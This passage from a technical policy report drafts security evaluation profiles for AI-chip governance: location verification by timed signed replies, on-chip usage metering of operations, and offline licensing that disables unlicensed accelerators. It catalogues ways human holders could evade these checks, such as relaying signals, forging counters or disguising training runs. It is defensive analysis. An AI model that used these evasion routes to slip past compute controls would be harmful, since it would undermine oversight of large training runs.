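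Rajaraman and colleagues try to shorten the part of the path that the holder controls. They put a 5G radio and the signing hardware in the same package as the accelerator, so that the reply doesn't pass through the server's software or its network card. A licensed carrier, not the chip's owner, runs the base station. A profile for this design would include the radio in the target of evaluation and assume that the carrier is honest. The holder still controls some of the path and could forward the radio traffic over fibre from somewhere else. They acknowledge that it is still an open problem how the verifier can calibrate the cut-off without the owner interfering. The design also needs new hardware, and the amendment to the defence bill does not direct the Commerce Department to require it.

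### Draft objectives

The next table assigns each entry to the chip, its environment or both.

| Entry | Objective for the chip | Objective for the environment |
|---|---|---|
| T.Key | O.Key: keep the identity key secret from a holder with high attack potential | OE.Registry: register each key securely and cancel it if somebody extracts it |
| T.Substitute | O.Reply: sign only challenges received from outside, with a key unique to this accelerator, and only while the block is connected to its arithmetic units | OE.Challenge: use unpredictable challenges and never repeat one |
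| T.Move, P.Interval | O.Prompt: return the signed reply within a stated time of receiving the challenge | OE.Timing: time the replies, apply a safe cut-off and repeat the check on schedule |
| T.Silence, P.Silence | None | OE.Follow-up: investigate missing and late replies |
| A.Landmark | None | OE.Landmark: install, protect and inspect the servers |
| A.Path | None | OE.Path: use a speed that the holder can't exceed |

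O.Key and O.Reply could draw on the secure chip profile and its authentication package. A laboratory would test them with the usual attacks on keys, firmware and interfaces.

O.Prompt, which is less familiar, covers only the time from when the challenge reaches the chip to when the reply leaves it, because the chip cannot affect the network. Every millisecond of signing time adds 100 km to the bound at fibre speed and 150 km at vacuum speed, so a slow or irregular chip makes the check less useful. The drafter would probably have to define a new functional requirement for a maximum reply time. Testing it would be easy, since a laboratory can measure thousands of replies on a bench, including some while the chip is busy with other work.

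A verifier can safely subtract the signing time from the round-trip time only if it uses the shortest time in which the chip could sign. If it subtracted an average of 1 ms and a holder found a way to make the chip sign in 0.4 ms, the chip could be 60 km further away at fibre speed than the verifier calculated.

The draft lets the landmark measure the time, so the chip doesn't need an accurate clock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes the reverse, where the chip contacts the landmark and times the answer itself. The chip could then report that it is in a permitted area without revealing its position, and might not have to identify itself to the landmark. This is better for the holder's privacy, but it makes the chip's clock an asset. A holder who slowed the clock to half speed would make an 8 ms round trip look like 4 ms and halve the apparent distance. The drafter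 would need to add a threat against the clock and a requirement to detect interference with it.

### Location is a fact about the chip's surroundings

A laboratory could run the same chip in Bonn and in Shanghai and get equally valid signatures, because nothing inside the chip would differ. The maker can therefore guarantee at most an authentic and prompt reply, and someone else has to work out the chip's location from it.

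That inference holds only if the signature comes from the right accelerator, the server measures the time correctly, and the server is where the verifier thinks it is. The holder also must not have a faster route than the verifier allowed for, and every place within the calculated distance has to be acceptable. Only the first condition depends mainly on the chip. The claim "this chip is in Japan" therefore rests largely on objectives for the environment, which a laboratory doesn't test.

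In the Osaka example even this claim is too strong. A circle of 933 km around Osaka includes Seoul, and IAPS notes that it doesn't strictly exclude North Korea. The measurement does show that the chip isn't in Shanghai. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* similarly quotes Grunewald as saying that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". Ruling out locations is enough for an export control that names forbidden countries, but a rule that ties each chip to one building would need a landmark very close to that building.

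The drafter could widen the target of evaluation to include the landmark servers, so that the laboratory could examine their clocks, software and protection against takeover. The laboratory still couldn't certify where the servers would be in three years, or which cables the holder would rent. Widening the target would give the verifier better evidence about the measurement, but location still wouldn't be a property of the product.

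A certificate based on this draft could support a claim such as "The accelerator signs fresh challenges within 1 ms, and its identity key resists an attacker with high attack potential." A maker who advertised it as proof of "verified location" would be claiming more than the laboratory had examined. The conformance text should state this limit and require the guidance documents to explain how verifiers should choose landmarks, speeds and cut-offs.

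Whether the verifier can rely on the environment also depends on who holds the chip. IAPS distinguishes holders who spend little on cheating and fear discovery, holders who spend more but still want to avoid discovery, and holders who don't mind being discovered. It expects timed replies to deter most of the first two groups but not to stop every capable adversary, and compares the check to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. That standard is reasonable for an export authority deciding where to send investigators, but it is well below AVA_VAN.5, so a verifier should not assume that the chip's rating applies to the whole location check.

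### Satellite positioning

A product with a satellite receiver would do more of the location verification itself. The chip, or a receiver attached to it, would calculate its position to within about 3 metres in good conditions and sign the result. The draft would no longer need landmarks, O.Prompt or assumptions about network paths, but it would have to add the receiver to the target of evaluation and the calculated position to the assets.

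The main new threat would be a false signal at the antenna. IAPS cites researchers who built equipment to fake GPS signals for about $200. Authenticated signals are harder to forge but, as with the tachograph's receiver, they don't stop a holder from relaying genuine ones. Data centres tend to block satellite signals, so most sites would need an outdoor antenna. The profile would then need an objective requiring someone trustworthy to install and inspect it. The position would be more precise than with timed replies, but whether it was correct would still depend on the environment.

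Combining the two methods could help near borders. A satellite receiver can distinguish Gdansk from Kaliningrad, which a timed reply can't easily do. With both in use, a holder in Kaliningrad would have to falsify the satellite position and also keep the reply time short. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests satellite positioning as a supplement for such sites.

### On-site audits

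With an on-site audit, an inspector establishes the location by visiting the building, so the profile would need much less from the chip. It could drop O.Prompt and everything about landmarks and paths, and keep the protected key and the link between the key and the accelerator. The environment would have to supply honest inspectors, access to the site and a list of the chips that should be there.

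The chip still needs to prove its identity because serial numbers are easy to copy. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They recommend checking that equipment works, and note that a cryptographic proof of identity from a powered-on chip would be stronger evidence than its serial number. A profile would therefore include a threat, perhaps called T.Replica, and a function that lets an inspector challenge the chip directly, without trusting the holder's computer.

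Unlike timed replies, audits can cover chips in storage and are unaffected by network tricks, but they show where a chip is only on the day of the visit. This makes T.Move a more serious threat. Frequent visits at short notice would counter it, but they are expensive, and a hostile government can refuse them.

Avellar and Grunewald also describe a cheaper variant, in which the authority picks serial numbers at random and orders the holder to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Like the cut-off for a signed reply, the deadline limits how far away a chip can be, but the limit depends on the speed of freight rather than light. This limit is loose, because a holder could fly one chip back from a neighbouring country in time. Retrieving many would be harder. If a holder had diverted half of its chips and couldn't get them back in time, ten randomly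 chosen chips would all still be in place only about once in a thousand times.

The draft works best if its policies connect these methods. Avellar and Grunewald recommend timed replies as a continuous first check, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. P.Silence could specify which inspection follows a missed deadline and how soon it must take place. If the holder's country doesn't admit inspectors, the policy needs a different consequence, such as ending exports to that holder.

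## What a usage metering profile would state

A usage meter counts something that happens inside the chip, so a laboratory can test it more fully than a location check. Demand for a count comes mainly from rules on large training runs. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up a neural network's computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

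### What to count

A meter could count arithmetic operations, total instructions, clock cycles, data moved to and from memory, or data leaving the chip, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The meter could also try to label the type of workload. A profile needs a quantity that a laboratory can produce in a known amount, so that the laboratory can check the meter's reading against it.

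| Quantity | How a laboratory could test it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Run a calculation of known size | The profile must define an operation |
| Chip-hours | Run the chip for a measured time | Light and heavy use count the same |
| Data moved | Transfer a known amount | It is only loosely related to the computing done |
| Type of workload | Run a set of sample jobs | The result depends on the samples |

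Operations are the unit of metering that best fits the legal thresholds. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes 10¹² multiplications and nearly as many additions. A laboratory could run this calculation a thousand times and check that the meter rises by about 2 × 10¹⁵.

The profile still has to specify how to count operations. Chips usually multiply and add in a single step, and counting this as one operation instead of two would halve the total. Chips also work faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so the meter should keep a separate total for each format and leave the weighting to the verifier. Chip-hours can be used to set an upper limit on the operations performed, since no chip can do more than its peak rate multiplied by the elapsed time.

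### Three ways to build the meter

One of the three designs Ansari compares spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each tracking a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. An attacker who defeats one block still faces the others. But the blocks are exposed, with no single protected boundary, and Ansari thinks the transistor budget looks tight once the maker adds defences against power analysis and glitches. Eurosmart's profile for security blocks also excludes blocks with scattered parts, so a drafter could not build on it for this design.

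A second design, flexHEG, puts one guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure, where it monitors all traffic to and from the accelerator. One processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it is a single point of failure. Ansari found nothing published on how much it would slow the accelerator.

Another difficulty is that the amount of traffic does not measure how much arithmetic the accelerator does. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor could take its count from the accelerator's own counters, work it out from the programs sent to the accelerator, or estimate it from power use. The first two methods depend on the accelerator behaving as its maker says. As a check, the guarantee processor could recompute a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to match the speed of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell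 chip. A laboratory would have to evaluate either this check or the accelerator's counters.

The third design reuses the performance counters that accelerators already have. The H100 counts operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic on its links. This is the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a dishonest holder because the maker designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with privileged access to the host computer can reset, forge or suppress such counters. A laboratory testing at AVA_VAN.5 could probably defeat them quickly.

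Ansari suggests reusing counters for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed processors for international verification. Ansari rates on-chip metering of any kind as "requires R&D" and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to become widespread.

Monfared and colleagues try to do without trusted counters. Their verifier sends the GPU a calculation and times the result, which arrives late if the GPU is busy with other work. They present a delay as an indication of use, not proof. The test could serve as a spot check on a meter, since a slow result from a GPU whose meter shows no work would need explaining.

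### A draft security problem definition

Like the location tables, the tables here are an original draft. The target of evaluation includes the meter, its stored total, the signing function and every path by which work reaches the arithmetic units. The draft reuses the identity key and the threat T.Key from the location draft.

| Entry | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Asset: count | The total number of operations the chip has performed since manufacture. It must be complete and must never fall. |
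| Asset: attribution | The link between a count, one chip and one period. |
| Asset: workload | The holder's models, data and methods. They must stay confidential, including from the verifier. |
| T.Undercount | The holder uses the arithmetic units in a way that the meter does not fully count. |
| T.Rollback | The holder resets the total or restores an earlier one. |
| T.Report | The holder withholds a report, repeats an old one or presents one from another chip. |
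| T.Leak | The verifier, or someone who intercepts reports, learns about the holder's workload from them. |
| P.Unit | The meter counts operations by the published rules, separately for each number format. |
| P.Gap | If a chip's report is missing, the verifier assumes that the chip ran at its peak rate since its last report. |
| P.Disclosure | Reports contain only the listed figures and cover no less than a stated period. |
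| A.Registry | The verifier has a complete list of metered chips and knows who holds each one. |
| A.Unmetered | Holders do not have enough unmetered chips to change the result. |

| Entry | Objective for the chip | Objective for the environment |
|---|---|---|
| T.Undercount, P.Unit | O.Count: count all operations within a stated error, in every operating and test mode | OE.Check: compare counts with a second source, such as power use |
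| T.Rollback | O.Forward: keep the total through power loss and updates, and never lower it | None |
| T.Report, P.Gap | O.Report: sign the total with a fresh challenge, the chip's identity and a report number | OE.Gap: follow up missing reports |
| T.Leak, P.Disclosure | O.Minimal: release only the listed figures, and show the holder each report | OE.Privacy: protect the reports and limit who sees them |
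| A.Registry, A.Unmetered | None | OE.Registry: track chips from manufacture to disposal |

A laboratory would test O.Count by looking for work that does not raise the total, such as arithmetic done outside the main matrix units or while a debug mode is active.

O.Forward is harder to meet than it looks. Flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, is slow to write and wears out, so the meter can't save every increment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests saving the total at intervals, such as once an hour, and fitting a capacitor that holds enough energy for one last save when the power fails. Without the capacitor, a holder could time power cuts so that the stored total hardly rose.

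Another option in the same work is to round the total up at every start. For a chip with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, rounding up by a full hour's work would add 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is about 0.35% of the chip's monthly total at 40% utilisation, so an honest holder could tolerate an occasional crash.

At this rate, a 64-bit counter would run out after about five hours and start again from zero. Petrie and Aarne allow 12 bytes for each count, which would last more than two million years.

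O.Report uses a running total because it makes lost reports less harmful. If the March report goes missing, the April total still includes March's work. The verifier subtracts one signed total from the next, and its own challenges mark the start and end of the period, so the chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock. In a data centre with no outside connection, staff could carry the challenges and reports in and out. If a chip never reports again, P.Gap counts it as running at the peak rate, about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations a month, so the holder of a broken chip would have a good reason to hand it over for inspection.

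T.Leak is a threat to the holder, who is the attacker in most of the other threats. A monthly total reveals little, but a reading every few milliseconds might reveal how long each training step takes and how the developer has organised it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites earlier research that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals. P.Disclosure therefore sets a minimum period. The threat is more serious for a guarantee processor than for a simple counter, because the processor can read the traffic itself and a flaw in the processor could expose the model.

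### Adding up the chips

Suppose a chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a training run uses 40% of it. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so:

- one chip performs 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²¹ operations a month;
- 10²⁵ operations take 10²⁵ / (1.04 × 10²¹) ≈ 9,600 chip-months.

That could be 3,200 chips working for three months, or a single chip working for about 800 years. No chip in the run comes near the threshold, and a certificate for the chip can establish only that each chip's own count is sound. Someone else has to collect thousands of reports, check that none is missing and add them up, so the draft needs another objective for the environment, OE.Sum.

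Because the readings from many chips are added together, the profile should limit the average error across a product line much more tightly than the error of any one chip. Random errors of about 5% per meter largely cancel, leaving the total for 9,600 chips off by only about 0.05%. But if every meter reads 5% low, the total is also 5% low, and a run of 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations appears to be under the threshold.

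The verifier also has to decide which counts belong together. Adding up the counts from all of a company's chips is simple, but a company with 100,000 of these chips would exceed 10²⁵ operations in three days, even if it only answered users' questions. If the verifier instead accepts the holder's account of which chips worked on what, the holder can report one large run as several small ones. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could be reported as 58 separate jobs of 10²². *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tamper-proof limits on the operations each chip may perform, but lists task splitting as a remaining risk.

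Petrie and Aarne propose having the chips do part of the adding. Whenever a guarantee processor sends data to another accelerator, it attaches a log of every accelerator whose work could have influenced that data, with the number of operations each has performed. The receiver merges this log with its own and keeps the higher figure for each source. Separate entries prevent double counting. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total on chip A would count its own 2,000 twice and reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. A log for a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes accelerators normally exchange.

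Data from outside is the weak point of a per-run limit, because a developer could save a half-trained model, bring it back as "training data" and start a new count. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to vouch for large inputs, or would delay them. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay before results could re-enter, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations.

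A laboratory could test this log on a small cluster, so the profile could make part of the adding up a functional requirement. The chips could also keep the exact figures private. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes combining signed receipts into a statement that a model took fewer than a given number of operations.

To show that it has *not* carried out a large run, a developer would have to account for the whole capacity of its data centres, with receipts for all the other work they did. This evidence is only as complete as the list of chips, because an unmetered cluster doesn't appear in any log. A.Unmetered is the assumption that no such cluster matters. That is reasonable while few companies make advanced chips and authorities track sales, but doubtful for a country that makes its own or already holds a large stock of older accelerators.

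### Telling training from other work

If the meter could label each job as training or something else, the verifier could exclude operations that went toward answering users. Ansari reports that classifiers using measurements such as power and network traffic have identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures in cooperative settings. As of April 2026, Ansari could find no systematic test against operators who disguise their work. Three sets of experiments have since partly filled that gap.

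Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine GPU models. They then tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. It did worst on unfamiliar disguises that exploited knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, detecting between 43% and 87% of them. These results depend on the holder being unable to forge the readings, which current chips do not guarantee.

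Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this assumption by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200. In practice the verifier would own the probe, and the holder's software could not change its readings. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The four ways they tried to disguise training cut its speed by 28% to 69%. When tested on each disguise after training on the others, the classifier detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth, which mixes a light form of fine-tuning with inference, 48% to 88% of the time, and an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. They tested only one GPU, and they note that a probe needs physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

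*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything different, so it needs no examples of cheating. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. However, the reference recordings must be free of undeclared training. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of disguised training and raised no alarms on declared work. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

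These methods are accurate enough to help a verifier decide where to send inspectors, but "The chip shall report whether a job is a training run" would still be a poor functional requirement. A laboratory could measure average accuracy on a set of samples, but at AVA_VAN.5 it also has to look for a single disguise that works. A holder would do the same, and can test disguises in private on its own chips until one passes. False alarms are also a problem. Rahman and Tajdari report that 3.06% of windows without training were misclassified. With 30-second windows and evenly spread errors, a chip that never trained anything would cause about 88 false alarms a day.

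A certificate covers an exact version of the firmware, so each time the classifier is retrained to catch a new disguise, the laboratory would need at least to review the new version. Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training and inference, because it alternates between generating answers and updating the model, and Ansari expects the two to become harder to separate. A training run also uses thousands of chips together, and one chip may handle only a small part of it.

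A better requirement would have the chip deliver signed readings of named quantities, at a stated rate and accuracy, in a form that nobody can replay. A laboratory can test each of these properties. The verifier would run the classifier on its own computers and could retrain it at any time without changing the certified product.

Readings taken every second would give the holder less privacy than a monthly total and would break the draft's limit on disclosure. Petrie and Aarne mention a possible compromise: the detailed logs stay on site, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and the verifier sees them only after an incident. The profile would then have to protect the stored logs against deletion and state what entitles the verifier to open them.

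## What a licensing profile would state

A licensed chip counts its own work, as a metered chip does, but it stops when its permission runs out. The licensing authority can stop a smuggled chip by no longer signing permissions for it, without having to find the chip or reach it over a network. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, compares this to a dead man's switch and considers it necessary because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. But a lawful holder's chips also stop if a permission fails to arrive, so the profile has to protect the holder as well as the authority.

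### How a licence works

Offline licensing, in Petrie's 2025 version, works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, its allowance is zero and some of its essential circuits are off.
2. The chip generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the holder passes to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key and sends the licence back.
4. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key, which the maker has built into the circuit.
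5. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the essential circuits stop until another valid licence arrives.

The nonce prevents the holder from using a licence twice, because the next request contains a different number. Each nonce has 128 bits. If a million chips each made 20,000 requests a day for five years, the authority would sign about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences, and the chance that a new nonce matched any of the old ones would be about 10⁻²⁵.

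The allowance disappears when the power goes off, so a chip that a smuggler unplugs and ships abroad doesn't work when it arrives. Restoring an old copy of the chip's permanent memory, which could defeat a badly designed meter, doesn't bring the allowance back because it isn't stored there. The drawback is that a lawful holder also needs new licences after every power cut.

Counting work also avoids the need for a trustworthy clock, but it makes the length of a licence uncertain. An allowance that lasts a week at the chip's peak rate lasts 17.5 days at 40% utilisation.

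### From firmware to thousands of blocks

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposed an earlier version for existing chips that puts the check in the accelerator's firmware. Each licence names one chip and contains a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. The chip accepts only licences numbered higher than the last one it used. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under eight days at 1.5 GHz.

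For this version, the chip must reject firmware that its maker hasn't signed, prevent a return to older firmware, and have some permanent memory that the holder can't rewrite. Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 has all three features, and estimates that a robust version would take about six months to develop.

It is unclear how much of the protected memory is free. One-time fuses are the safest place to record used licences, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would allow one licence every 18 days over five years. Longer licences would use fewer bits but let a chip run longer after the authority had withdrawn its approval.

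The firmware is also a single point of failure, because one flawed signed release could unlock every chip whose holder hasn't installed a later version. The 2025 design instead relies on thousands of scattered security blocks, the same ones that could serve as a meter. Each block runs the whole protocol independently and controls a simple but essential circuit, such as a switch that sends data left or right. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

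Checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 of the 40,000 transistors that Petrie allows for each block. That leaves roughly 4,000 for the random number generator, the counter, the controlled circuit and any defences, which supports Ansari's doubt that the defences would fit.

Glitch detectors are necessary because an attacker who makes a block accept a bad signature doesn't need to know any secret. Protection against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as power consumption, matters less here because checking a signature uses only a public key. The figure of 40,000 transistors per block is probably too low, but the design doesn't depend on it. There is room for blocks four times the planned size, since 10,000 of them would occupy about 2% of an H100 instead of 0.5%.

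A shared mistake is a more serious weakness. If all 10,000 blocks are copies of one design, a flaw in its logic affects them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs:

- A block without a random number generator builds each nonce from its own identity and a counter. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 one-time memory bits.
- A block with a shared secret key doesn't depend on public-key cryptography, which quantum computers might break.
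- A block without any cryptography holds 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to reveal 50 that the block chooses. After about 100 licences, half the secret could be known, and guessing the rest of a licence would take about a year at one attempt per second.

The last two designs put secrets on the chip, so they would need the side-channel protection that the main design can largely do without.

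### A draft security problem definition

The tables below, like those for location and metering, are an original draft. The target of evaluation includes the blocks, the circuits they control, and the logic that carries nonces and licences to and from the blocks. Petrie treats this logic as untrusted because it can't forge a licence. But if it fails, the blocks receive no licences, so a profile that protects availability has to include it.

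| Entry | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Asset: allowance | The work the accelerator may still do. It must rise only with a valid licence and fall with use. |
| Asset: public key | The built-in key for checking licences. Anyone may know it, but nobody may change it. |
| Asset: nonce | The random number in a licence request. It must be new, and unpredictable until the chip releases it. |
| Asset: availability | The ability of a lawful holder to use the accelerator at its normal speed. |
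| T.Forge | The holder makes the chip accept a licence that the authority did not issue. |
| T.Reuse | The holder uses one licence several times or on several chips. |
| T.Bypass | The holder runs work that does not reduce the allowance, or continues after it reaches zero. |
| T.Proxy | The holder obtains a licence for an unapproved chip by presenting its request as that of an approved one. |
| T.Denial | An attacker stops a lawful holder's accelerators by destroying the authority's keys, cutting off the supply of licences or causing a fault in the blocks. |
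| P.Issuer | Only the named authority may issue licences, and a stated number of its key holders must take part. |
| P.Term | No chip may hold an allowance for more than a stated number of days' work at its peak rate. |
| P.Service | The authority answers lawful requests within a stated number of hours. |
| A.Keys | No attacker controls enough of the authority's keys to sign a licence. |
| A.Approval | The authority knows which chips it has approved and who holds them. |

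| Entry | Objective for the chip | Objective for the environment |
|---|---|---|
| T.Forge | O.Verify: accept only licences that match the built-in public key, and keep that key unchanged | None |
| T.Reuse | O.Fresh: make a new nonce for each request and accept one licence for it | None |
| T.Bypass | O.Gate: do no useful work without an allowance, in any operating or test mode | OE.Sample: examine some finished chips for altered circuits |
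| T.Proxy, A.Approval | O.Bind: accept only licences that name this chip | OE.Registry: keep the list of approved chips correct, and sign only for chips on it |
| T.Denial, P.Service | O.Serve: accept valid licences promptly, warn when the allowance is low, and keep false stops below a stated rate | OE.Continuity: keep spare keys and a second way to deliver licences, and answer on time |
| P.Issuer, A.Keys | None | OE.Keys: divide the power to sign among independent key holders |
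| P.Term | O.Cap: refuse any licence that would raise the allowance above the maximum | None |

**T.Bypass** covers work that avoids the blocks. The maker would have to show from the chip's layout that every path for computation and data passes through several of them. OE.Sample is a check on the factory, where someone could add a hidden bypass to a whole production run.

The profile needs T.Proxy because a random number doesn't identify the chip that produced it. An approved company could forward requests from smuggled chips among its own. O.Bind prevents this without putting a secret on the chip. The request includes the chip's permanent identity, and the authority repeats that identity in the licence. If a holder gives a false identity, the licence won't work on the chip that needs it. O.Bind doesn't help if an approved chip has moved and its registered owner keeps applying for its licences,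 so the authority still needs location checks or inspections.

**P.Term** needs a limit inside the chip. Otherwise a holder could collect many licences while approved, keep the chip powered on and continue using it for months after losing approval. The firmware version has a similar problem, because holders can store unused licences. Petrie suggests that the authority, before issuing more licences, require signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old ones.

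**A.Keys** is an assumption because the chip can't distinguish a signature made with a stolen key from the authority's. Anyone who steals the private key can issue unlimited licences. The maker of the firmware version could respond with an update containing a new public key, but whoever controls the maker's signing key could then unlock the chips too. The 2025 design builds the public key into the circuit, which prevents anyone from replacing it by mistake or fraud but also makes it impossible to replace after a theft.

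### What carries over from the secure chip profile

In the main licensing design, the integrity of the circuit matters most, whereas the secure chip profile is largely about protecting secrets. An attacker who reads every part of a block learns nothing that would help to sign a licence, but one who replaces the public key, or alters the circuit that reports whether a signature is valid, no longer needs a licence from the authority.

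| Part of the secure chip profile | Use in a licensing profile |
|---|---|
| Random numbers (FCS_RNG.1) | Keep, but require secrecy only until the chip releases the number |
| Malfunction (FRU_FLT.2, FPT_FLS.1) | Keep, and define the secure state |
| Abuse of functionality (FMT_LIM.1, FMT_LIM.2) | Keep, and forbid unlicensed work in test modes |
| Physical manipulation (FPT_PHP.3, FDP_SDI.2) | Keep, and cover the public key, the counter and the controlled circuits |
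| Probing and leakage (FDP_SDC.1, FDP_ITT.1, FPT_ITT.1) | Make optional, for blocks that hold secrets |
| Assumption about embedded software | Omit for blocks that run no software |

The random number clause needs the most careful editing. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales require that an attacker get no information about the numbers a chip has produced, but a licensed chip gives its nonces to its holder, who is the likely attacker. Predictable nonces would still be dangerous, because a holder who could work out a chip's next thousand nonces could obtain licences for them while approved and use those licences after the approval ended.

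The malfunction clauses fit well, but each security target has to define the secure state that the chip enters outside its operating limits. For a licensed chip, the allowance could return to zero and the block could be ready for a new licence. Permanent shutdown would be just as secure for the authority, but a brief power disturbance could then leave a lawful holder's accelerators unusable.

The clauses on test features need a new prohibition. The existing policy protects only data, software and design information, so it might not rule out a test mode that runs the arithmetic units without a licence.

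An author couldn't delete the leakage clauses and still claim conformance to the secure chip profile, because strict conformance means meeting all of that profile's requirements. A separate profile that borrowed the useful clauses would be clearer. It could put the confidentiality requirements in an optional package for blocks with secret keys.

### Availability as an asset

The secure chip profile doesn't list availability among its four security concerns, although FRU_FLT.2 requires the chip to keep working under conditions it should tolerate. Otherwise, Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales accept that a chip may stop. For data moving between parts of the chip, the standard let them choose protection against disclosure, modification or loss of use, and they chose only disclosure. This suits a bank card, because a failure affects one customer and the bank can replace the card. But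 if a licensing authority lost its only key, every accelerator that depended on it would permanently stop working within days.

T.Denial therefore covers attacks on the holder by outsiders, such as a hostile state or criminals demanding a ransom. An authority that refuses licences for improper reasons is a separate problem. Petrie lists remedies for lost keys, stolen keys and broken communications, but several of them make another danger worse.

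Keeping encrypted copies of the key in several countries protects against loss but gives thieves more targets. Theft is harder if several parties must sign, but one missing party may then be able to prevent any signing. Suppose three parties each hold a key, and each key has a hypothetical 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen, all independent.

| Keys needed to sign | Chance that nobody can sign | Chance that a thief can sign |
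|---|---|---|
| The only key there is | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |

A two-of-three rule is the best compromise here, and Petrie mentions a two-thirds rule in the firmware proposal. The risks would be higher if all three parties used the same flawed equipment. Ansari discusses shared control of training runs and finds no prototype and no settled answer to what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

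The number of signatures is another problem. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day, would need about 230,000 signatures per second. No official could review them individually, so the keys would have to be kept in automated systems, which are easier to attack than a key in a vault. Signing all of a chip's nonces together would reduce the rate to about 23 signatures per second, but each block would then need a way to check that the signature covered its own nonce.

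If a million chips were split into ten batches, each with its own key, the theft or loss of one key would affect only 100,000 chips. But the authority would have to guard ten keys instead of one, so an accident with at least one of them would be more likely. A designer could also build in a second public key for emergencies and give the matching private key to a different body, but that private key could also be stolen.

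Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that the authority has time to restore a broken connection. If a chip can hold a 14-day allowance and its holder renews it weekly, the chip can keep working through a week-long outage. But a holder who loses approval can also keep using the chip for up to 14 days. This delay matters less for smuggling, because a chip loses its allowance when someone unplugs it. A lawful holder whose power fails during an outage loses the allowance too. Storing it in permanent memory would prevent that loss, but the chip would then need protection against someone restoring an old copy.

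Nonces and licences could also travel by satellite, or on a storage device carried by courier. The authority can't sign emergency licences in advance, because the chips haven't yet produced the nonces. At 16 bytes per nonce, a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kB, and 100,000 such chips would send 16 GB, which fits on a memory stick. Petrie's estimate of about 10 kB per chip would suit a design with a few hundred blocks. Petrie expects some holders to worry that the nonces could carry secret data out of an isolated data centre, since random numbers are hard to distinguish from encrypted information.

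**Reliable blocks.** Having thousands of blocks makes the feature harder to defeat but gives it more parts that can fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly stopping for good during the chip's life, and one stopped block could spoil the results, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail, or about 1,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000. Petrie expects the usual methods for making circuit blocks reliable to reduce this risk. One such method routes work around broken parts, but an attacker could exploit that by breaking blocks deliberately. A glitch detector that resets the allowance will also sometimes respond to harmless disturbances. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, even rare false alerts could cause difficulties in a cluster of thousands of chips.

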